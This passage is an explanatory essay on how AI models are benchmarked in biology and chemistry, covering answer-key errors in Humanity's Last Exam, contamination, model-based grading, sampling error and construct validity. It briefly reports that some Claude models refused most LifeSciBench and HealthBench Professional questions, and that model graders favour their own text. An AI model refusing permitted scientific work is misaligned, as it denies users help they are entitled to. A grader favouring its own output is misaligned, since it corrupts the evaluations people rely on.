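Laurent and colleagues compared matching parts of the old and new benchmarks and found that every model scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one, LABBench2. They attribute the drop to open-ended answers and to more realistic tasks in which the model must open a file or find the source itself.

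Part of the drop occurs because the model can no longer score by lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from *n* options, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A model that knows half the answers scores 62.5% on four-option questions and 50% when it has to write the answer. Blind guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, so it cannot explain the whole drop. Options also help a model that knows a little, because it can rule some out or work backwards from them.

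The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because most of the questions also changed, with longer protocols and more obscure database questions. The figure and table questions give better evidence because they present the same image in different formats. In the easiest version, the model sees only the image. In the next, it gets the whole paper as a PDF and must find the right figure or table. In the hardest, it gets no document and must find the paper too. Scores fell at each step. The models read isolated figures well and tables even better, so much of their difficulty lay in finding the evidence.

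Models did much better on questions about the text of papers, patents and trials when they could search the web and run code. Scores on questions about supplementary files also rose but remained much lower, perhaps because those files mix PDFs, spreadsheets and images. Database questions were still among the hardest in the benchmark, even with tools. Web search does little to help a model pick the right record from several with nearly the same name.

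The models scored almost equally on sequence tasks when they could run code. Code helped most with calculations such as GC content, as one would expect, since programs count letters easily and language models often miscount them. Scores were generally similar whether the sequence was in the prompt or in a file. For cloning, however, files helped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 when they had tools, probably because the sequences often exceed 3,000 letters and code can handle them without the model copying them out. GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the necessary file types, so its low score on those tasks reflects that limitation rather than its ability in biology. All the models did very poorly when they had to fetch the sequence themselves.

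These models are about a year old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps, but the limits of the benchmark's design remain. Laurent and colleagues write that LABBench2 covers abilities that are "easily measurable yet fundamental", depends on reliable marking, and omits wet-lab work, ambiguous goals and projects that run for days or weeks. They would like future versions to combine the separate tasks into a full workflow, from searching the literature to interpreting an experiment.

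### Filtering out easy questions

A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them, so benchmark makers usually discard some questions before release. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) used people to filter its questions. After an expert wrote a multiple-choice question in biology, physics or chemistry, other experts in the same field answered and criticised it. Skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps questions that experts could answer and most people from other fields could not. The answers are therefore hard to look up, and the experts' agreement gives some assurance that the key is right.

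Humanity's Last Exam used language models to filter its questions. Contributors submitted questions through a website that tested them on GPT-4o, o1 and other leading models of 2024. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and reviewers and organisers chose the 2,500 in the public set from these. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, checked them by hand and removed those that were easy to find online.

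This procedure almost guarantees low initial scores. GPT-4o, one of the models used to filter the questions, scored 2.7% on the finished exam. The paper says the low scores are partly by design, but also presents them as evidence of a marked gap between models and experts. A test assembled from questions the models failed is not enough to support that second claim.

The filter also increases the proportion of questions with wrong keys. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question is kept. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190, but it removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% (50 in 240). This effect occurs whenever questions are accepted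 only if a model fails them, and only a careful check of the keys afterwards can undo it.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to verify the full solution to each question, which would have been slow and expensive with questions this specialised. They mainly checked whether each question met the guidelines.

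In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. It judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Three of the four people who wrote the audit, Laurent, Bou and White, also worked on LABBench2, so they know how such questions are made but also have their own benchmark to promote.

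The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset that the audit had proposed. They estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. Counting a question as faulty whenever a single expert dissented would raise the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, and they argue that this difference in counting explains most of the gap. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something decisive, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The makers add that some answers rest on a contributor's unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which an outside reviewer might wrongly treat as a claim needing proof.

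One expert's objection is weak evidence against an answer, and results from the chemistry benchmark *ChemExplain* (2026) support this. Eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the papers behind them. Individually they averaged 73.3%, but their collective choice matched the key on 94% of the questions. When two or three of them disagreed with the key, they usually disagreed with one another as well, which suggests gaps in individual knowledge more than a faulty key.

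The defence of answers that rest on unpublished experiments is less convincing. If the only support for an answer is in the contributor's notebook, nobody else can tell whether the question is deep or mistaken. Even the makers' own estimate, that 18% of the keys in these subjects are wrong, is high. At that rate, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82%, and a model that scored well above that would have to be reproducing the errors.

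The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. To get this figure, they had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with faults like those found in the sample, and repeated the exercise on a fresh 200. After release, they invited the public to report errors, and they have announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

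A larger correction came from Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs affect only the written explanation, which plays no part in scoring, so the share of questions with a bad key is smaller than the almost three-quarters that were repaired or left uncertain.

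The scores allow a rough estimate of the share of text questions that were changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on all the text questions together. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The scores of most other models give nearly the same share. This share doesn't measure how many keys were wrong, because some changes only fixed notation, and the 689 uncertain questions, which nobody repaired, may have more wrong keys. The repairs also focused on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

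One chemistry question needed a small repair because the molecular masses it gave for a complex of three proteins and three lipids could not add up. A model that reasoned correctly would have reached a contradiction. With corrected values, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501, which fits cardiolipin, a fat found in mitochondrial membranes.

Correcting the exam raised the scores of all seven models compared but did not change their order. Wrong keys seem to have weakened claims about how far models are from expert knowledge more than claims about which model is better. The gains may be overstated, because models took part in the checking, and a reviewer who sees several of them agree on an answer may be more inclined to accept it.

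### Contamination and hidden items

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for long runs of words from the test, though this search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders do not have the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as a model that answers the published wording correctly but fails when someone changes the numbers, or one that does better on questions written before its training ended than on similar questions written later.

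Comparing a model's scores on published and hidden questions is the most direct way to check whether earlier exposure to the questions helped it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI keep a private set for this comparison, and later added a second from questions received after the launch. They also list models released after the exam became public separately, because their developers could have seen it. GPT-5, in that group, scored 25.3%, against 8.0% for the earlier o1, but the public scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference is due to ability.

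Such a comparison needs many questions. If a model scores around 70% on FrontierScience, the difference between its scores on the 160 published questions and on 540 equally hard hidden ones has a standard error of about four percentage points. A leak that raised the published score by three or four points would look the same as chance variation. Only a gap of eight points or more would be good evidence of a leak.

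New questions avoid the problem of leaked answers for a while. With templates, a program can easily insert new sequences, so memorised answers to old versions become useless. Laurent and colleagues also chose obscure database entries that a model was unlikely to know from training. Neither measure prevents a developer from training a model on the same kind of task, which can raise its score even if no questions have leaked. Zhu and colleagues trained a model this way, using questions modelled on MaCBench.

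Answers can also leak during the test, because an agent with web search may find the benchmark and its answers online. Sivakumar and colleagues blocked this by allowing network access only to the model's provider. But they published their 15 design tasks with the marking code and reference solutions, and future models may encounter these in training.

Keeping all the questions and answers private would prevent most leaks but make the answer key harder to challenge. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. Outsiders have not been able to check the exam's hidden sets in the same way.

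## How answers are marked, and what a score can show

Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether an answer agrees with it. Benchmarks do this by comparing the answer with a fixed text, running code on it, having an expert judge it, or having a second language model apply a list of criteria, and each method leads to different kinds of mistakes.

### Exact match and code checks

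Under exact match, an answer earns credit only if it is the same as the key. The rule is easy to apply and always gives the same result, and it works well for a letter chosen from a list. It is harsher on sequences and numbers. *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues' paper on the OpenAI benchmark of that name, includes a cloning task that asks for overhangs, the short single strands that hold two pieces of DNA together. At one joint the key is GGTG on the vector's side, which pairs with CACC on the insert. An answer of CACC for the vector would identify the right joint but give the sequence of the wrong strand. The task specifies the strand, so it is fair to mark this answer wrong, but it would get the same score as a sequence that matches neither strand.

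Numerical answers need a tolerance, because a sound analysis may otherwise fail just for using different software. In another task from the same set, any odds ratio between 11 and 13 is marked correct. If the range is too wide, a wrong method may also pass.

Some tests, including ones used by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, have items in which the model must select every correct option. If an item has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Scores on such items therefore look low even for people who know a lot, although blind guessing would earn only about 3%.

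A program can accept any answer that works, as the cloning simulators described earlier do. But it checks only what its author thought to include, so it rejects some sound designs and may accept bad ones. For example, a simulator that compares only the final DNA sequence will pass a plan with three unnecessary steps.

### Marking by experts and by models

Nobody can list every acceptable answer to a request such as "review this analysis". An expert can recognise a good answer that the question writer did not foresee, but experts often disagree. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which five people compared the reports in each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. On average, any two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

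Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement between markers that would occur by chance. It is calculated as *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, observed agreement of 58% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Specific criteria probably help markers agree. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks rather than science, pairs of experts decided whether answers met each criterion on a list, and their kappa was 0.59.

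Expert marking is also slow. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria, so marking one answer per task from five models requires 95,100 decisions. At one minute each, they would take nearly 1,600 hours. Developers therefore often use a language model instead. The model receives the answer and a rubric, which lists criteria and the points each is worth, and decides which criteria the answer meets. A program then adds up the points.

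On simple decisions, model graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The best graders in *PRBench* reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts. Agreement is lower on finer scales. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model graders matched the experts' combined verdict on 92% of validity checks of answers but on only 66.7% of scores on a five-level scale, where nearly all the mismatches were by a single level. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between models and people rose by about 20 percentage points when the markers had two options instead of three. Part of that rise is due to chance, since two markers are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. Even with two options, agreement was 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

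Random marking errors largely cancel out over many criteria, but consistent bias does not. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model graders almost always agreed with experts that an answer failed a criterion, but they also failed some answers that the experts passed. The paper suggests that the models treated partly satisfied criteria differently. Strictness matters most when there is a pass mark. If a grader withholds 10% of the points an answer deserves, a true score of 75% becomes 67.5%, which fails a 70% threshold.

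Model graders also tend to favour their own text, one of the known faults listed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Running the grader again will not expose this bias. The paper also cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

Length can also inflate a score, because an answer that mentions more things will meet more criteria. OpenAI adjusts for length when it scores models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe no such adjustment for LifeSciBench.

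### LifeSciBench: 750 tasks and a pass mark

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June 2026. The 173 people who wrote its 750 tasks all had a PhD and at least two years of industry experience. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, from handling evidence to communicating results, and just over half come with files such as gel images, spreadsheets or raw instrument output. The model can search the web but gets only one turn, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can clarify a request or revise an answer after feedback.

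Each task has its own rubric, with 25 criteria on average. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, and it passes at 70% or above. Experts reviewed every task in at least two rounds. Each rubric had to rest on an answer that reviewers could verify or on at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. Another 453 scientists then rated the finished tasks, and more than 96% agreed that they were realistic, well grounded and useful. This is good evidence for the quality of the tasks, but it does not show how accurately the grader applies the rubrics.

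One of the printed tasks gives the model measurements of gene activity at many spots across a slice of cervical tumour. The model must sort the spots into four groups, name the main type of cell in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies. The printed criteria add up to 76 points:

| Part of the answer | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue analysis | 30 | Finding two tumour groups (10) and no immune group (10), and identifying the two groups of supporting tissue (5 each) |
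| Possible drug targets | 21 | Naming five proteins (3 each) and giving statistics for one of them, F3 (6) |
| Treatment | 25 | Choosing two of the proteins, NECTIN4 and HER3 (5 each), naming a drug for each (6 each), and adding a caveat about immunotherapy (3) |

An answer that earned every point except the 25 for treatment would score 51 out of 76, or 67%, and fail. That seems right, since the scientist asked for a recommendation. But Liu and colleagues leave out some criteria, which cover the statistics for the individual proteins. If each of the other four proteins carried the same 6 points for statistics as F3, the full rubric would total 100. The same answer would then score 75% and pass without recommending any treatment.

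Under the printed point values, an answer could also miss both 10-point findings about the tissue and still pass with 74%. An answer that made a good case for a drug against F3 would get credit for naming F3 as a possible target but none for recommending it. The rubric therefore partly measures agreement with the experts who wrote and reviewed it.

Five models took the test:

| Model | Developer | Mean score | Tasks passed |
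|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.399 | 13.0% |

The mean score and the pass rate can rank models differently. A model that scored 69% on every task would average 69% and pass nothing, while one that scored 100% on half the tasks and zero on the rest would average 50% and pass half. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's tuned life-science model, often earned partial credit without passing. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. A scientist who can finish a partial answer may care more about the mean, and one who wants to use the output directly should look at the pass rate.

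GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of the tasks with files or links. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may reflect harder subject matter. Liu and colleagues report that difficulties were most common when a model had to extract information from a large file or complex figure and then use it in a decision.

GPT-Rosalind also did poorly on tasks that required exact answers, passing 14.8% of those with a numerical answer and 24.0% of those that asked for a sequence or structure. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter marking may explain some of this, because a small slip in calculation or formatting can fail the whole answer. It adds that the failures still matter, since researchers need to use many such outputs directly. GPT-Rosalind's advantage over GPT-5.5 was largest on criteria about explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising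 work, and almost zero on criteria that required the model to construct something.

The comparison included no models from Anthropic or Meta, and no Chinese models. It also had no human scores, so readers can't tell whether passing 36.1% of the tasks is poor or better than most biologists would manage in one attempt. Liu and colleagues say that experts re-marked a sample of answers, but they report no agreement figures and don't name the grading model. If it was an OpenAI model, its marks may have been biased towards OpenAI's own models, which made up three of the five compared.

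OpenAI says that it designed LifeSciBench to measure and continuously improve GPT-Rosalind, the model that scores highest on it. Choosing among versions of a model by their scores on a test somewhat inflates the final score, even if none of the tasks entered the training data.

In September 2026 OpenAI published LifeSciBench scores of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say whether these were mean scores or pass rates. Both are slightly above GPT-Rosalind's mean score of 57.6% and far above its pass rate of 36.1%, so the size of the improvement depends on which measure OpenAI used. A footnote calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the tasks may also have changed. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions, and listed no scores for Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

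### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its writers could have chosen, and a different selection would have produced a different score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks. For GPT-Rosalind's pass rate of 36.1% on 750 tasks, the calculation is √(0.361 × 0.639 / 750), or about 0.018. A range of roughly two standard errors on either side gives a 95% interval. The same pass rate would mean much less on a smaller test:

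| Number of tasks | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.8 percentage points | 33% to 40% |
| 20 | 10.7 percentage points | 15% to 57% |
| 10 | 15.2 percentage points | 6% to 66% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. On the full LifeSciBench, the 10-point gap between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation. The 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is smaller than its standard error. Comparing the models task by task could settle such close cases better, because some tasks are hard for every model, and subtracting the scores on each task removes that shared difficulty.

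Subgroup results are much less reliable than overall results. LifeSciBench, for example, has only nine scientific communication tasks. GPT-Rosalind passed 71.1% of them and GPT-5.5 passed 56.3%, but this gap is no larger than the standard error of either score. OpenAI advises caution about this category.

The formula overstates the error when tasks allow partial credit, because such scores vary less than passes and failures do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, ran each model once on 20 laboratory decisions, each with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33% to 49%).

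If each of the 20 tasks were marked only as a pass or a fail, GPT-6 Astra's score would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Treating the roughly 420 criteria as independent questions would give a margin of about 5 points, which is too small because a model that misunderstands a task will miss many of its criteria. The published margin is about 7 points, and even that is too wide to show which of the two leading models is better.

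News reports often rank models by differences of this size. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led MedChemBench in November with 84.5% of the available credit, against 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 99 cases, so the standard error of each score could be as high as 3.6 points. The order might well reverse on another 99 cases.

A small standard error shows only that a similar selection of tasks, marked the same way, would probably give a similar score. It does not account for errors in the answer key, a biased grader or a one-sided choice of topics, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not fix any of these.

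### Tools, effort and repeated attempts

A model can have several scores on the same benchmark, depending on how it is run. On the LABBench2 leaderboard run by Edison Scientific, Gemini 3 Pro has a mean score of 0.564 with tools and high reasoning effort, and about 0.40 without them. This 16-point gap is almost twice the gap between first and fourth place on the leaderboard. The two runs may not cover quite the same parts of the benchmark, but comparing one developer's base score with another's tool-assisted score would still show more about the setups than about the models.

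Developers can also choose which setting to report. In its September table, OpenAI reported each model's highest score across all effort levels. This is a fair way to show what a model can do at its best, but choosing the highest of several noisy results pushes the score up. If four settings were equally good and each result had an independent random error of one point, the highest of the four would be about one point too high on average.

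Extra attempts can raise a score much more. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving every task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. OpenAI reports scores for both one and four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% in four, whereas the formula predicts 96% for four. The model must have had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks, so repeating them helped little. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four.

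The average score over several runs estimates what a user will get from one request, while the best score shows what is possible if the user can recognise a correct answer among several.

A score also depends on how refusals are treated. Counting them as failures, as Sivakumar and colleagues did in their cloning test, gives a score closer to what an ordinary user gets. If the refused questions are about as hard as the others, leaving them out gives a score closer to the model's knowledge. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI had Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused, so the result describes the two models together.

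### What "better than experts" means

Whether a model does better than experts depends heavily on who the experts were. When Rein and colleagues tested people on GPQA, specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, below the 70% that OpenAI uses as its expert baseline, and skilled people from other fields scored 34%. A model that scored 50% would do worse than the specialists but could still be called "better than PhD-level scientists" on the basis of the second group's score, assuming that most of that group had doctorates.

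Even within a field, comparing a model with the average expert can mislead, because experts specialise. In a hypothetical virology test with equal numbers of questions on five groups of viruses, each virologist gets 60% right on the group they study and 20% on the other four. If everyone answers every question, the average is 28%. A model that scored 45% on every group would be well above that average but below the specialists in each group. A laboratory that already employs the right specialist would gain little from the model's broader knowledge, but one that needs advice across all five groups might gain a lot.

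Time and tools also affect comparisons between models and people. Models score higher with search and code, and people probably do too. A fair comparison would give both sides the same files, software and web access, and pay the people enough to make a serious effort. It would also report how long the people took, because an expert who has five minutes for a question that would normally take an afternoon sets a low human baseline.

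Scientists can also ask one another for help. The chemists in the ChemExplain study were right far more often as a group than individually, so a model scoring 85% would score higher than the average chemist there but lower than the group.

The best-known comparison for biology, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs of each. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virology, the top score rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on the biology part of GPQA and on LAB-Bench's cloning questions.

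Running each model ten times makes its average score more reliable, but does not reduce the sampling error from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. Justen also found that asking models to write out their reasoning did not help much, whereas models with built-in extended reasoning usually did better. Scores on some older tests levelled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign of saturation and of errors in the benchmarks.

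Models have since moved further ahead on the virology test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest OpenAI model a score of about 61% on the full test, which includes images, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is harder to interpret. If each item had five statements and counted as correct only when all five were judged correctly, 21.6% would correspond to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and 61% to about 91%. The model would still be well ahead, but it would be misleading to call it nearly three times as good.

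SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer from its scores and tested a version with some of its biological safeguards switched off. The result is therefore evidence about the model's knowledge rather than the help the public can get from it. Labels such as "expert virologists" and "PhD-level experts" also do not specify how long people had, what they could look up or whether the questions fell within their own specialities.

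On the other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. It remained far above the median expert on all of them. The advantage over experts also depends on the kind of task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models do best, and exceed expert baselines, on well-documented tasks that centre on code, while their results are closer to the experts' on tasks that call for biological creativity.

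## The argument that broad claims outrun the evidence

Even a correctly marked score with a narrow margin of error describes only how a model did on the items in a test. A claim about the model's ability in biology goes further, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies that kind of inference. They call something that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

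A high score can have little to do with the ability a benchmark was designed to test. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with extra training reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. The models very likely inferred the answers from the wording of the questions.

### What makes a test valid

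Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model plans biology experiments. Four kinds of evidence would bear on its validity:

- **Coverage.** The items should sample every important part of planning, including controls, sample sizes and what to do when a step fails. A set made up entirely of cloning questions would leave most of this out.
- **Agreement with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity).** Models that do well should also do well on other tests of experimental planning.
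- **Separation from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).** Scores should follow those other planning tests more closely than they follow, say, a history quiz.
- **Prediction (predictive validity).** Models with higher scores should produce plans that work better in a laboratory.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists in whoever takes it and causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane apply validity to the conclusions people draw from a score, each of which needs its own support. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, whose account is the oldest, hold that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other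 abilities and to things people can observe, and that a valid test gives scores that fit this network. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models because it doesn't require showing that a model contains a thing called reasoning.

The network account also helps explain why calling a model an "expert" is risky. Biologists who know what an enzyme does can usually also tell when a gel looks wrong, because they learn both in the same years of training. An exam can therefore indicate many abilities that it doesn't test. Readers tend to make the same inference about a model, whose abilities may not occur together in the same way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from Kane the practical rule that the more abstract the conclusion, the stronger the conditions the evidence has to meet.

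### The argument in four premises

1. A claim that a model is broadly competent in a science covers tasks and fields in which nobody has tested it.
2. The evidence for such claims consists mostly of scores on self-contained prompts in a few subfields.
3. These scores support the claim only if performance on the tested tasks carries over to the untested ones.
4. For most benchmark suites, nobody has shown that it does.

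If the premises hold, the scores do not establish the claim. The claim may still be true, since a model could be an excellent biologist even if no existing benchmark could show it.

### What developers actually claim

Premise 1 is hard to deny when a claim is unqualified, but developers often qualify theirs. OpenAI prefaced the gains it reported for its updated life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, with "in our evaluations". Justen's title limits the claim that models outperform experts to "challenging biology benchmarks". The title of OpenAI's paper *FrontierScience* (2026) uses "expert-level" to describe the tasks, not any model. Critics of the statement "AI is better than biologists" are often responding to something no developer wrote.

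Some qualifications do very little to limit a claim, though. The *FrontierScience* paper states that the benchmark is meant to assess "real-world scientific capabilities", yet one of its two levels consists of short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads. Anthropic advertises a product that works "like a skilled scientist" without tying the claim to a particular test. The argument therefore has to be applied to each statement separately. It is no objection to "our model scored 77% on FrontierScience", but it is a considerable objection to a broader headline that someone else bases on that score.

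### How realistic the tests are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best general evidence for premise 2. It reviews how researchers build benchmarks for language models, starting from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 papers and answered a list of questions about each one.

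Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Researchers invented at least some of the tasks for 40.7% of the benchmarks, and all of the tasks for 28.5%. In 81.3%, at least part of the scoring relied on exact match. In 12.3%, all the items came from the datasets that were easiest to obtain, so good coverage depends on chance.

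These figures describe benchmarks in general, and only up to 2024. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside the conferences, including many of the tests behind current claims about science. Coding the papers involved judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was a moderate 0.52 after correcting for chance.

Newer science tests are more realistic. Several described earlier, including LABBench2 and the cloning simulations, involve files, tools and multi-step tasks. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that most science benchmarks are "written to be scored", and they used real requests instead. They work for K-Dense, a company that runs a scientific agent, and they took the requests from the first messages in a sample of its users' sessions. Nine models carried out the requests from start to finish in identical isolated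 computing environments, completing 1,602 runs. Three language models scored each run on eight dimensions, with the identity of the model that produced it hidden.

Almost half of the marks (47.6%) fell below the 8-point threshold. Scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33, and accuracy was lower for all nine models. A scientist who judged the reports by how well they read would therefore tend to overrate their scientific accuracy.

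K-Bench is a good answer to the complaint that nobody tests realistic work, at least for work on a computer. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, although it still holds for most benchmarks and for nearly all of ecology. But K-Bench's requests come from one company's customers, and language models grade the answers, with no check on whether a conclusion later held up in a laboratory. Even a task that closely resembles real work can be a poor guide to how a model will do at other real work, so the rest of the argument depends on whether performance carries over from one to the other.

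### One ability or many

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks also tend to do well on coding, law exams and chemistry, and the correlation is surprisingly strong. If a single ability explains this, a biology benchmark could be good evidence about biology tasks it doesn't include, and premise 3 would be easy to satisfy.

Researchers study this possibility with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. In the adaptation that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, benchmark tasks take the place of test questions and models take the place of the people answering them. The simplest version has one common factor:

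*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a model's score on benchmark *i*, and *f* is the model's level of the common ability. The loading *L*ᵢ measures how strongly the score depends on that ability, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the score that comes from features specific to the benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. When the scores and the common ability are in standard units, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

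Several studies have found one dominant factor in language models' test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a commercial leaderboard with tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard, so its result is not independent of Zhu's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores from developers' reports and outside evaluations.

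| Study | Models with the scores analysed | Tests | Variation attributed to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of what the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of the total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of the total |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for human test batteries at 40 to 60% of the total. School and university subjects show the same pattern. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) treats the ability behind each of 56 subjects as a direction and measures its angle from general ability. The median angle was only about 6 degrees, but the largest was nearly 50 degrees.

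This is the best reply to the argument, and it should raise confidence that a model with excellent scores on tested tasks will be good at many untested ones. How much depends on what the factor is. Scores may rise together because newer and larger models are better at everything, much as height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren of different ages. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the drop runs from below zero to almost 33 percentage points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are more capable.

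Kearns suspects that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, but a comparison in the same thesis makes this less convincing. Rescaling the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation with ability, without using any information about size, replaced the dominant factor with three that explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share above 90%. The number of abilities researchers find evidently depends partly on their statistical choices.

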